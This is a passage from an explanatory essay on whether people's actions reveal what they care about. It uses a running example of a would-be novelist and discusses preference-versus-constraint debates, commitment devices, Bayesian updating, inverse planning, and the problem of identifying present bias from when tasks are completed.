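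Mowshowitz also feared that the argument would punish people for helping. Denmark subsidises Greenland, and it could help many more people by spending the money elsewhere. Someone might conclude that the Danes don't care about helping people, even though a country that helped nobody would escape the criticism. Gwern, whose writing had prompted the example, replied that he had instead meant that the subsidy was so inefficient as charity that it probably wasn't charity at all. An inefficient act can be evidence that the person has a different goal from the one they announce. Hanson's suspicion about lobbyists has this form, and it is more plausible when someone can name the other goal and show that the act serves it well.

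One reader objected that IQ tests had been around for a century, so employers had had plenty of time to adopt them. Mowshowitz agreed that this mattered. He thought that if nobody uses a well-known, easily copied, clearly effective and reasonably priced method over a long period, that is much stronger evidence of indifference than one person failing to use it on one occasion. After a century, ignorance of the tests is an unlikely explanation for employers not using them.

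The concession applies less fully to one person than to competing companies. If employers wanted clever staff and testing worked, a company that tried testing should have done well, and its rivals would have copied it. Nadia faces no such competitive pressure to stop staying at home. If she is naive about her present bias, she can spend years sincerely planning to start going to the library next week. Still, after ten years she could not say that she hadn't got round to finding out about the room.

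Even a sound version of the argument may show only that someone exaggerated how much they care. A commenter, Dagon, thought "doesn't care about X" could always be restated as "cares more about other things than they claim". Mowshowitz disagreed, because "doesn't care" is a much stronger claim, and people often use it to make others look bad. He also denied that each person has a fixed amount of caring to divide up. If Nadia has told everyone that her novel matters more to her than anything else, ten years without a visit to the library would be good evidence that she exaggerated, but she might still care about the novel more than about most things.

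### Caplan's gun to the head

Nadia could also reject premise 1 by saying that she can't write after a day at work. Caplan (2006) proposed a test for claims like this in *The Economics of Szasz*, which defends the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain behaviour by what people want (preferences) and what limits their options (constraints). Caplan argued that flu and paralysis are constraints, but most mental illnesses are just unusual preferences.

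To distinguish inability from preference, Caplan asked whether we could change what a person does by changing only their incentives. If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun to his head, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man would not get up and walk even under that threat. Much milder incentives often work on drinkers. Caplan cited research in which a high percentage of heavy drinkers and drug users stopped in return for a moderate payment.

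The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has answered Caplan several times. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he compared Alice, who has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with Bob, an executive who has flu. This week both are exhausted, can't concentrate at work and spend their free time in bed, yet Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint. Caplan replied in 2020 that flu affects both what people want and what they can do. When he has it, he doesn't feel like lifting weights, but he also can't lift as much.

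Alexander's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) answered that being able to lift less is not why anyone minds having flu. He thought he could suppress a cough at gunpoint. He had once had a form of shingles with no visible rash and could hardly stop scratching, but he would have sat on his hands to save his life. Someone with a migraine would leave their dark room for somewhere loud and bright if threatened in the same way. By Caplan's test, a respiratory infection therefore gives people a preference for coughing, and a migraine gives them a preference for lying in the dark and groaning.

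In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander added that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. When you hold your breath, you always seem able to hold it for one more second, yet most people couldn't last three minutes for any reward. Similarly, Nadia might be able to write after work on any given evening, but not on three hundred evenings in a row.

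If Nadia would write tonight at gunpoint, she is able to write tonight, and "I can't" is not literally true. This supports premise 1. But she would also write at gunpoint if she had no interest in novels, so the test doesn't show whether she cares. It also doesn't show whether she approves of how she spends an ordinary evening, because it replaces her choice between writing and television with a choice between writing and death.

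To describe that second question, Alexander distinguished goals, which are preferences that people want to have, from urges, which they would rather be without. He suggested that the brain compares the strengths of competing plans and carries out the strongest, a picture he took from research on lampreys. He illustrated it with made-up figures for a man who wants to stay sober and look after his family:

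| What happens | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has a strong urge to drink | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug that weakens the urge and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist gets him to picture what he loves about his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He deposits 20,000 dollars that he gets back only after a sober year, and reads a book about choices over time | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
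| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

The man loves his family as much in the last row as in the others, but he relapses there because he is grieving and has lost the support of his meetings. Threatening him with a gun would add thousands of points to staying sober, so he would stay sober in every row. The real brain is surely more complicated, but the example shows how behaviour can respond to incentives while a person's goals stay the same.

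Caplan agreed that people often wish they had different preferences, but he was more suspicious of what they say about it. In 2006 he observed that drinkers can deflect blame by expressing regret and a desire to change. Alexander answered with an alcoholic who attends meetings three times a week for three years, goes on one binge and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. It would be very odd to go that far to keep up a pretence. Caplan replied that remorse doesn't prove illness, since Judas felt guilty about betraying Jesus and hanged himself without being sick. Caplan may be right about illness, but if Judas's remorse was real, his betrayal did not show that he was indifferent to Jesus.

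We can learn more from small payments than from guns, though small payments are easy to misread. Suppose Nadia would write tonight for a few dollars. The payment only has to close the gap between writing and television, so its size does not measure what the novel is worth to her. In the earlier example of present bias, writing lost to television on the night by only 0.75 units, so any immediate payment worth more than that would have got her to write. Her friend therefore can't conclude from the small sum that the novel is worth almost nothing to her.

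### Paying to restrict later choices

Anyone can say they regret giving in to temptation, but some people pay to make it harder for themselves to give in later. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. Beeminder, a company that charges its customers when they miss their own targets, argues on its blog that paying for such a device also reveals a preference. If I pay to stop myself from watching television, my choice reveals that I don't want to be watching it. The company was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that everyone is equally good at managing time, but that some people won't admit they are doing what they want.

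Beeminder has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the argument goes slightly too far. If someone signs a contract on Monday, it is hard to dismiss Monday's preference as mere talk, but we still don't know whether that preference or Tuesday's should count.

Caplan wrote that if people were really divided against themselves in this way, stickK, a website where people sign commitment contracts, would be a technology giant. This is the friend's argument again, with self-control as the goal and stickK as the easy way to reach it, and the same replies apply. Many people have never heard of stickK, naive people think they won't need it, and others expect to fail and lose their money.

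For two decades, the best-known experiments on the subject were in Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). The paper reported that most students who could choose binding deadlines for three essays set some of them before the end of the course, even though they gained nothing by handing work in early and lost marks if they missed a deadline. It also reported that people proofread better with deadlines they had set themselves than with a single deadline at the end, and better still with evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters.

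These results can no longer count as evidence. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 at Wertenbroch's request (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). Two days earlier, Uri, Joe and Leif had published what they called evidence of fraud in the proofreading study (*Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, 2026). Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and said he could not answer the questions they raised from his remaining records (*An Update*, 2026).

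Hyndman and Bisin (2026) repeated the proofreading study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*. In the 2024 preprint, 120 participants had three weeks to find errors in three tedious texts. They earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost 2 dollars for each day they were late. Of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines, 37 set one for each of the first two texts and 35 for the third. But neither these deadlines nor evenly spaced ones had a detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Of the 120 participants, 51 never handed in the first text, whereas all 60 participants in the original data handed in all three.

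The replication therefore reproduced the desire for deadlines but not their usefulness. It is also unclear how much the participants wanted them. Those who came to a Friday session set their first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the end, while those who came on a Tuesday set it only 4.7 days before, although the same staff ran both sessions in the same way. A person who likes to plan ahead might also set a deadline when an experimenter offers one.

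In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a trial with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached smokers on the street. A smoker could open an account with 50 pesos of their own money, about one dollar, and add to it for six months. The account earned no interest and allowed no withdrawals during that time. At the end, the smoker took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

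Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, or about 20 per cent of a month's income. Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they accepted, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the six-month test than a control group. If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, roughly 27 in every 100 of them passed because of it (3 divided by 11). In a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake, the difference was still between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points, and 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed. Karlan was president of stickK at the time and Zinman was one of its advisers, but they disclosed this, and the bank had chosen at random which smokers would get the offer.

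We can't infer that the 89 per cent who declined the account didn't care about quitting. Some probably enjoyed smoking and had no wish to stop, but others may have thought they could stop without help. Still others may have doubted that they could stop at all, which would have made the account a bad bet for them.

Of the smokers who accepted, 66 per cent failed to quit. Premise 3 implies that they didn't care about quitting, because they had money at stake and knew how to keep it. But if they didn't care, it is hard to explain why they opened an account that could never pay them more than they put in. A few may have deposited a dollar to please the person from the bank. Giné and colleagues suggest that some were overconfident, and that others knew they would struggle and wanted to make a serious attempt. The smokers who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits than those who succeeded,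 perhaps because they cared less from the start, or because they could tell they would fail and stopped depositing.

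## How evidence from one act and from many adds up

A smoker who deposits money to help himself quit and then fails the test gives an observer two conflicting pieces of evidence. Nadia's friends have far more than two, because on every free evening she either writes or doesn't. They can combine all this evidence using Bayes' rule if they can estimate the likelihood ratio of each act.

### One evening

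The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that Nadia cares are the probability that she cares divided by the probability that she doesn't, so 80 per cent corresponds to odds of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). Each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if she cares) / P(observation if she doesn't)

A friend starts out 80 per cent confident that Nadia cares about writing a novel. The friend guesses that people who care skip writing on 60 per cent of their free evenings, and that people who don't care skip it on 95 per cent. One skipped evening multiplies the odds that Nadia cares by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers them from 4 to about 2.53. The probability is then 2.53/3.53, or about 72 per cent.

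An evening of writing would multiply the odds that Nadia cares by 0.4/0.05 = 8 and raise the friend's confidence to 97 per cent. This is a larger change than a skipped evening would cause, because people who don't care hardly ever write. Before the evening begins, the friend should think there is a 67 per cent chance that Nadia will skip it. The friend's confidence after each possible result, weighted by that result's probability, averages exactly 80 per cent, the same as before the evening. So a friend who loses confidence after every lapse but gains none after an evening of writing is making a mistake, whatever the figures.

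Another friend, who had never believed Nadia's talk about the book, might start at 50 per cent and drop to 39. The two friends would still disagree about Nadia, but they would agree on how strong the evidence from that evening was.

### Six evenings in a row

If Nadia skips six evenings, the first friend might multiply the odds by 0.63 six times, which reduces them to about 0.25 and the friend's confidence to 20 per cent. This assumes the evenings are independent once we know whether Nadia cares, so that knowing what she did on the first five wouldn't help us predict the sixth.

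But people who care about their novels are not all alike. Perhaps half of them are habitual delayers who skip 95 per cent of evenings, and the other half skip only 25 per cent. The average is still 60 per cent, so one skipped evening lowers the friend's confidence to 72 per cent, as before. The chance of six skips in a row is 0.95^6, or about 0.735, for a delayer and close to zero for the others. It therefore averages about 0.368 for people who care, compared with 0.735 for people who don't. The six evenings together halve the odds that the person cares, from 4 to 2, which lowers the friend's confidence to 67 per cent.

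| Evenings skipped in a row | Confidence if the evenings are independent | Confidence if half of those who care are habitual delayers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 61% | 68% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |

In the last column, nearly all the evidence comes from the first two evenings. After one skip, the friend should think that if Nadia cares, she is probably a delayer (0.95/(0.95 + 0.25), or 79 per cent). This makes the second skip less surprising, and its likelihood ratio is 0.85. By the sixth skip the ratio is 0.999, because delayers and people who don't care behave the same way each evening. A year of television would leave the friend at 67 per cent.

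That limit depends on how common delayers are. If only one in ten of the people who care were delayers, enough skipped evenings would bring the odds down to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, a probability of 29 per cent. To estimate how common delayers are, Nadia's friend needs some knowledge of other people who write novels, or of how Nadia treats her other projects, and can't get it by watching her more closely as she writes this one.

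Repeated acts with a common cause amount to one piece of evidence. If Nadia had flu all week, the six evenings she didn't write show only that she was ill. The same goes for evidence in her favour. If she were a ghostwriter paid by the page, her pay would explain all of a hundred evenings of work.

Under the second calculation, if Nadia writes on the seventh evening, the friend's confidence hardly changes, though the same act on the first evening would have raised it to 97 per cent. This is because delayers and people who don't care both write on 5 per cent of evenings. The friend needs to see something the two groups do at different rates. If 30 per cent of delayers who care would pay for a writing class, and only 2 per cent of people who don't care would, her signing up would multiply the odds that she cares by 15 and bring the friend's confidence to 97 per cent.

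### Running a model of choice backwards

The friend guessed the 60 and 95 per cent figures. Inverse planning calculates such figures instead. The observer writes down a model of how people with given preferences, beliefs and biases choose, then works out how probable the observed acts are under each combination. Bayes' rule then gives the combinations that best explain the acts. Psychologists also use the method to describe how people interpret one another. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, even one action can lead observers to revise their estimate of what someone wants or believes.

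Most of these models assume that the probability of a person choosing an act is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the act's expected utility given what the person believes, and α measures how reliably they pick the better option. If α is 0, they choose at random, and as α grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

In the earlier example of present bias, television was worth 6 units to Nadia on Tuesday, and an evening's writing would bring her 7 units later. An observer doesn't know about the 7. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that writing brings her either 7 units or 3, that she either has no present bias or has a β of 0.75, and that α is 1:

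| Later value of an evening's writing | Present bias | Value of television tonight | Value of writing tonight | Chance of television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 6 | 7 | 27% |
| 7 | β = 0.75 | 6 | 5.25 | 68% |
| 3 | None | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | β = 0.75 | 6 | 2.25 | 98% |

If the observer considers the four rows equally likely at first, one evening of television lowers the probability that writing is worth 7 units from 50 to 33 per cent. For an observer who rules out present bias from the start, and so considers only two of the rows, it falls to 22 per cent. After six evenings of television, the probability is 6 per cent for the first observer and 0.05 per cent for the second. The first observer can also infer that if writing is worth 7 units to Nadia, she is almost certainly present-biased, since an unbiased person who valued it that much would hardly ever skip it six times in a row.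 This is joint inference, in which the observer estimates preferences and biases together because the same acts are evidence about both.

Economists and computer scientists arrived at this choice rule separately. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields use the same formula, which economists call multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers call softmax, but interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. For example, Nadia may have had a headache on Tuesday. If so, an observer who calls that evening an error would misjudge how well she manages her life.

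The standard economic version also assumes that these unseen reasons are independent from one occasion to the next, given the circumstances the observer can see. That is reasonable for headaches but not for a lasting tendency to delay, so an economist who applied this version to Nadia's six evenings would treat them as independent, as her friend did at first. To avoid that, the economist has to include the tendency in the model as a fixed trait.

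Inverse planning works at a large scale when people's aims are fairly clear. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Everyone on those trips wanted to reach a destination, so the model only had to learn how they weighed things like traffic, distance and scenery, whereas in Nadia's case the goal itself is uncertain.

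### Donuts and a vegetarian cafe

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into a model of this kind to address cases like the daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model that predicts another cigarette every day will be right nearly every time, but it may still be wrong about what the smoker values.

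An imaginary agent walks across a small map to find somewhere to eat. It can choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each meal has some value on arrival and some a moment later, so donuts can be tempting up close but worse overall. The model starts with uniform priors and estimates together what the agent likes, what it believes about which places are open, how steeply it discounts, whether it is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy its choices are.

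On one map, the agent takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. If it had wanted donuts all along, it could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer. Two explanations fit well in the model, either that the agent's choices are very noisy or that the agent is naive. If it is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out in that direction, but not so much more that it could walk past the donut shop.

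On a second map, the agent reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts. A sophisticated agent would do this because it would foresee the temptation. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, there is another explanation, as with Nadia's wet walk to the closed cafe. The agent may have been heading for noodles and settled for a vegetarian meal.

Evans and colleagues then gave the model three episodes, two in which the agent ate donuts and one in which it took the longer route to the vegetarian cafe. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. This probability rose further when the researchers assumed beforehand that very noisy choices were less likely. A version of the model without present bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts, so it could explain the trip to the cafe only as noise.

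To test whether such conclusions are sensible, the researchers compared them with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for one of the two routes. They knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and had evidence from two earlier episodes that it liked the cafe. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

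The second experiment left out the earlier episodes and the assurance about beliefs. The 31 people who saw the donut route and the 40 who saw the longer one explained it in their own words. They most often gave the three kinds of explanation that the model scored highest. One person thought that the agent "did not know there was a closer location" for donuts, and others thought it liked the second branch better. People mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than present bias, and the model also scored them higher. Evans and colleagues explain that present bias accounts for these routes only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range, whereas the other explanations work for many values.

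In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut meals and the one vegetarian meal, and 54 per cent of them judged that the agent preferred the cafe. The match with 0.59 is less impressive than it looks. If each person gave an either-or answer, the margin of error is about 14 points each way, twice the margin given in the paper, so the true split could easily be even or favour the donuts. The 54 per cent is also a share of people, whereas 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every judge had been 59 per cent confident in the cafe and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the cafe. The experiment does show that many people don't just count visits, because then nearly everyone would have chosen the donuts.

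Nobody could check whether the model or the judges were right, because the agent was imaginary and had no preferences except any the researchers gave it. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human opinion.

### Alice's nine days

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans used a similar model on a case closer to Nadia's. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1 unit, or relaxes. If she does the work, she later receives a reward, minus a tiny penalty for each day she waited. Work done after day nine earns no reward. The observer knows all this except how much Alice values finishing, and sees her wait until the last possible day.

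Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice, who puts off a task day after day. The first assumes that she chooses well apart from some unknown amount of random noise. If the task is worth doing, she should do it on day one, so each day of waiting is evidence that it isn't. By day six, the model gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort it takes. The second model allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never gives a high probability that she doesn't care. In this model, all her delays have a common cause, so the sixth day of waiting adds little evidence beyond the second.

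When Alice finally does the task, the first model's estimate of how much she cares only returns to roughly where it began. Waiting eight days and then working is very unlikely for someone who chooses well, and much more likely, at 1 in 512, for someone who tosses a coin each morning. Because the model cannot represent procrastination, it treats her nine days of choices as mostly noise, and random choices carry no information about what she values.

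The failure comes from the assumption about Alice, so more days of the same data wouldn't fix it. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the models would be larger with a longer deadline.

Present bias is not the only way to reach a last-minute finish, though. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, studied records of 173 psychology students who had to take part in at least seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester. Some finished early, some worked steadily, and some left most of the hours until the end. Simulated students could produce the late finish in several ways:

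- If the credit feels real only at the end of the semester, a student with ordinary exponential discounting does best to put the work off, and never changes their plan. Students who expect to get through the hours quickly can wait longest.
- If a student discounts future effort more steeply than future reward, they plan in week 0 to start in week 2, then in week 2 to start in week 4, and so on until the end.
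- A student may be waiting for an experiment that sounds interesting.

The first student would be a problem for both of Steinhardt and Evans's conclusions about rational people, because this student is consistent and cares about the credit but still waits. It matters whether the reward arrives when the work is done or on a fixed date. Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the curves by eye, so their results show that each explanation is possible but not which students it applies to.

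*Now or later* fits a model to the same kind of data and offers a better check than the opinion of judges. In that model, discounting, effort and efficacy (how much work a student gets done when they try) all help to explain the delays. The discounting inferred from a student's work also correlates with their choices between sums of money at different dates, and with how impulsive they say they are. Similarly, Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, treat a late form as a series of decisions to put it off until the next time step, with the effort and the reward both discounted. These models seem to capture something lasting about a person, which an observer needs to identify to avoid counting the same cause many times.

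Some delays could be evidence that a person cares about the goal. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* describes people who put off a task because working on it might show them that they aren't good at it. If this fear is stronger in people who care more about being good, caring about the novel would give Nadia an extra reason to avoid her desk. The likelihood ratio for a skipped evening would then be closer to 1. It could even be above 1, in which case each skip would slightly raise the friend's confidence that she cares.

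### Models of 2025 and 2026

The donut and Alice models are about ten years old, and researchers have since relaxed several of their assumptions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses much the same choice rule to infer both an agent's goal and its beliefs, which change as it looks around. *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates the limits of an agent's memory while the agent is still acting. Researchers have to specify how the agent forgets, such as by gradual decay, and the method then estimates how severe the forgetting is. That would help with Steinhardt and Evans's example of a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password, behaviour that a model without forgetting might mistake for a goal.

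Another assumption is that people already know what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. They prove results about what an observer can learn from two kinds of learner.

The first kind makes serious mistakes less and less often, so their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify the best option well just by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options, because the person may stop choosing them.

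The second kind learns their own values but still chooses by the softmax rule, so they sometimes choose inferior options. If α is known, the observer can then also work out how much more they value one option than another. For example, if α is 1, a viewer who picks thrillers three times as often as comedies values them about 1.1 units more (the natural logarithm of 3). Someone who occasionally chooses their second favourite therefore gives an observer more information than someone who never does.

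If Nadia took up fiction recently, her latest month of evenings should count for more than her first, because she may have skipped writing on early evenings before she knew whether she enjoyed it.

### Which acts are most informative

An act is informative when people who care and people who don't would behave differently. The cost of the act makes a large difference to this. In the softmax example with no present bias, compare an evening when writing means giving up 6 units of enjoyment with one when nothing good is on and it means giving up 1. These are the likelihood ratios for writing being worth 7 units to Nadia later, as against 3:

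| | Writing costs her 6 units | Writing costs her 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| She writes | 15 | 1.1 |
| She doesn't write | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Writing on an evening when she has to give up a lot to do it is strong evidence that she values it, and skipping an evening when she would give up little is strong evidence that she doesn't. Writing when she gives up little is weak evidence, because even people who put a low value on writing would probably do it then. Present bias only partly excuses skipping those easy evenings. With a β of 0.75, the last figure rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The friend's complaint about the library is right on this point.

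Infants seem to reason this way. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but had a harder path to one of them. The infants expected the agent to prefer the goal that took more effort to reach, which they could not have inferred by counting successes alone. The result held in three experiments, in which the difficulty came from the height, width or steepness of the path.

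#### Deliberate acts

A person's reflexes reveal little about their goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who instinctively hits back when attacked. They point out that labeling this as an action in software already assumes an answer to whether it reflects his values.

Habits are less clear evidence of what someone wants. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with long training carried on. Their presses had once been evidence that they wanted the food, but after enough repetition they kept pressing out of habit when they no longer wanted it. In the same way, Nadia's hundredth evening on the sofa may be worse evidence of what she now wants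 than her third was.

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for this. Their 264 participants watched a character take the same route two or eight times and then miss a new shortcut. When asked why it missed the shortcut, 43 per cent of those who had seen two trips mentioned habit or routine, compared with 57 per cent of those who had seen eight. But people still expected too much planning. Before learning what the character did, 86 per cent of those who had seen eight trips predicted that it would take the shortcut. In studies of real people in virtual mazes, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions.

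The speed of a choice might help an observer judge how strong a preference is, but it is ambiguous. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* points out that the choice itself doesn't show this strength, since a person would choose A over B whether they valued it twice as much or ten times as much. People tend to choose faster when the difference is large, but they also choose faster from habit than from planning. If Nadia reaches for the remote without a pause, she may strongly prefer television or she may not have considered anything else. If she hesitates for ten minutes first, she probably valued the two options almost equally that evening, which is some evidence that she still values the novel.

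#### Informed acts

As with Nadia's walk to the closed cafe, an observer can easily misread an act without knowing what the person believed.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine introduced a way to estimate such beliefs in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They first watch a person do tasks with known goals, and infer what the person must believe about the effects of their actions for those actions to make sense. They then use these beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown. In one test, 12 people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game. The method inferred where the players expected their controls to take the craft, and could then help them get it there. Nadia's friends could do something similar by noticing how she plans her holidays. If she always thinks she can pack in an hour and never manages it, she may also believe she can write the novel in a month, and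 see no reason to start tonight.

A single task isn't enough for this method. If a player has only ever tried to land in one place, we can explain everything they do by supposing they think every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that the same beliefs have to explain the player's actions in all the tasks.

#### Acts in varied circumstances

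Varied observations also help to separate causes that produce the same act on an ordinary evening. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. By that count, it could score higher than a model that includes the goal but makes a few small errors. Day 100 is more useful than the other 99 days for telling the two models apart.

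An observer can estimate in advance which circumstances are worth looking at. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) measures this by expected information gain, the average amount of uncertainty an observation should remove. At 80 per cent confidence, Nadia's friend has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the friend's original figures, watching an ordinary evening should remove about 0.08 bits. Suppose instead that a publisher asks for a chapter by Friday, and that 90 per cent of people who care would send one, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. Watching Nadia's response should remove about 0.36 bits, more than four times as much.

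Dubey and colleagues applied the measure to simulated planners who differed in how far ahead they looked and how much they could remember. The planners took a small penalty to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then chose a path through it. No single tree was best for every purpose. Nadia's friends also need different tests for different questions. The publisher's deadline is a good test of whether she cares, but she might meet it whether her trouble on ordinary evenings is present bias or fear of what her writing group will say. A better way to distinguish those two explanations is to see whether she writes more when nobody will read it.

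## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A better test helps Nadia's friends only if the explanations they are comparing predict that she would act differently in it. Economists call a preference or a bias identifiable if ideal data of a given kind would be enough to determine it. Present bias is not identifiable from when people finish tasks, although researchers often look for it there. A more general result covers data on everything a person would do in every possible situation.

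### Waiting for an easier evening

People who finish things at the last minute look present-biased, but a person with no present bias might also wait, because tomorrow could be easier. Suppose Nadia owes her writing group a short chapter every Friday night and has only Thursday and Friday evenings to write it. Over a year, she writes on one Thursday in four and otherwise on Friday. Here are two explanations, with δ equal to 1:

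| | Easy evenings | Middling evenings | Hard evenings | Average cost | How Friday's cost feels on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 25%, cost 2 | None | 75%, cost 6 | 5 | 5 |
| β = 0.75 | 25%, cost 2 | 50%, cost 4 | 25%, cost 8 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

In the first row, Nadia writes on easy Thursdays and waits on hard ones, because 6 is more than 5. In the second row, she also writes only on easy Thursdays. She waits on middling ones because 4 is more than 3.4, but would write on them if she had no present bias. An observer who doesn't know how hard her evenings are can't tell the two rows apart.

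Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that this problem is general. In their model, a person can do a task once before a deadline. The net benefit of doing it, which may be negative, is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. The observer never sees these benefits but knows each day's exact completion rate, the probability that the person does the task that day if they haven't already.

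Heidhues and Strack show that the completion rate never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and however well they foresee their own behaviour. With fewer days left, there are fewer chances of an easy one, so waiting is worth less and the person settles for harder days. They also show the converse. For any β and any completion rates that never fall, there is a distribution of benefits for which a sophisticated person would produce exactly those rates, and another for which a fully naive person would. They expect the same to hold for partly naive people, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

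To build the distribution, they choose a value of waiting for each day and put enough probability above it to produce that day's completion rate. The hard part is showing that the chosen values can always match those implied by the distribution, since the distribution itself determines what waiting is worth.

Completion times alone therefore give no information about β, even with unlimited data. A falling completion rate would refute the model, but only if it came from one person. In a group where some people do the task at once and the rest leave it to the last day, the pooled rate falls and then rises, even though nobody's own rate falls.

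Researchers can still produce an estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack use an example to show how much the shape matters. A person with no present bias has five days to do a compulsory task, and each day the benefit of doing it is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. On day four, waiting means accepting whatever day five brings, which is worth 0 on average, so the person acts only if the benefit is positive, which happens half the time. On day three, waiting is worth 1/4, because day four has an even chance of bringing a positive benefit, and positive benefits average 1/2. The person therefore acts only if the benefit is above 1/4, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives 30.5 per cent for day two and 25.8 per cent for day one.

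Now suppose an analyst sees these exact rates and knows that δ is 1 and what the true average and spread of the benefits are, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The true β is 1, but the analyst would estimate it at about 0.82 assuming a normal distribution, about 0.76 assuming a logistic distribution, and about 0.57 assuming an extreme-value distribution, which is lopsided. The normal distribution fits so well that a realistic amount of data would not reveal the error. The estimates would also seem plausible, since the meta-analysis of present bias put β at 0.750 for rewards other than money.

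Guessing the right family of distributions may not be enough either. In another of their examples, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine before it rises by 5 dollars. One has no present bias and typically finds paying as much trouble as losing 2.70 dollars. The other has a β of 0.7 and typically finds it only as bad as losing 1 dollar, but the trouble varies much more from day to day. The trouble follows the same family of distributions for both people, and their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 1 per cent.

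The analyst can learn more by also asking the person each day what they would pay to avoid the task. As the chances run out, the value of waiting drops quickly for someone holding out for an easier day, and more slowly for someone putting off the task because of present bias. These answers hardly help in the five-day example, where every β from 0.82 to 1.28 fits even if the analyst knows that δ is 1 and that the person is sophisticated. With twenty days of answers, the analyst can narrow β to a small range, but only if they know δ. Otherwise, a β of 0.84 still fits.

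The model also implies that even a sophisticated person never wants an earlier deadline if the benefits come from the same distribution every day. When a task is always unpleasant, for instance, someone who skips the first day of a long deadline then faces the same problem that a deadline one day shorter would have posed, only a day later. This implication is awkward for research on self-imposed deadlines, because nearly everyone who could set deadlines in the replication of the proofreading study did so. According to Heidhues and Strack, people who do this either don't have quasi-hyperbolic preferences or expect later days to be different.

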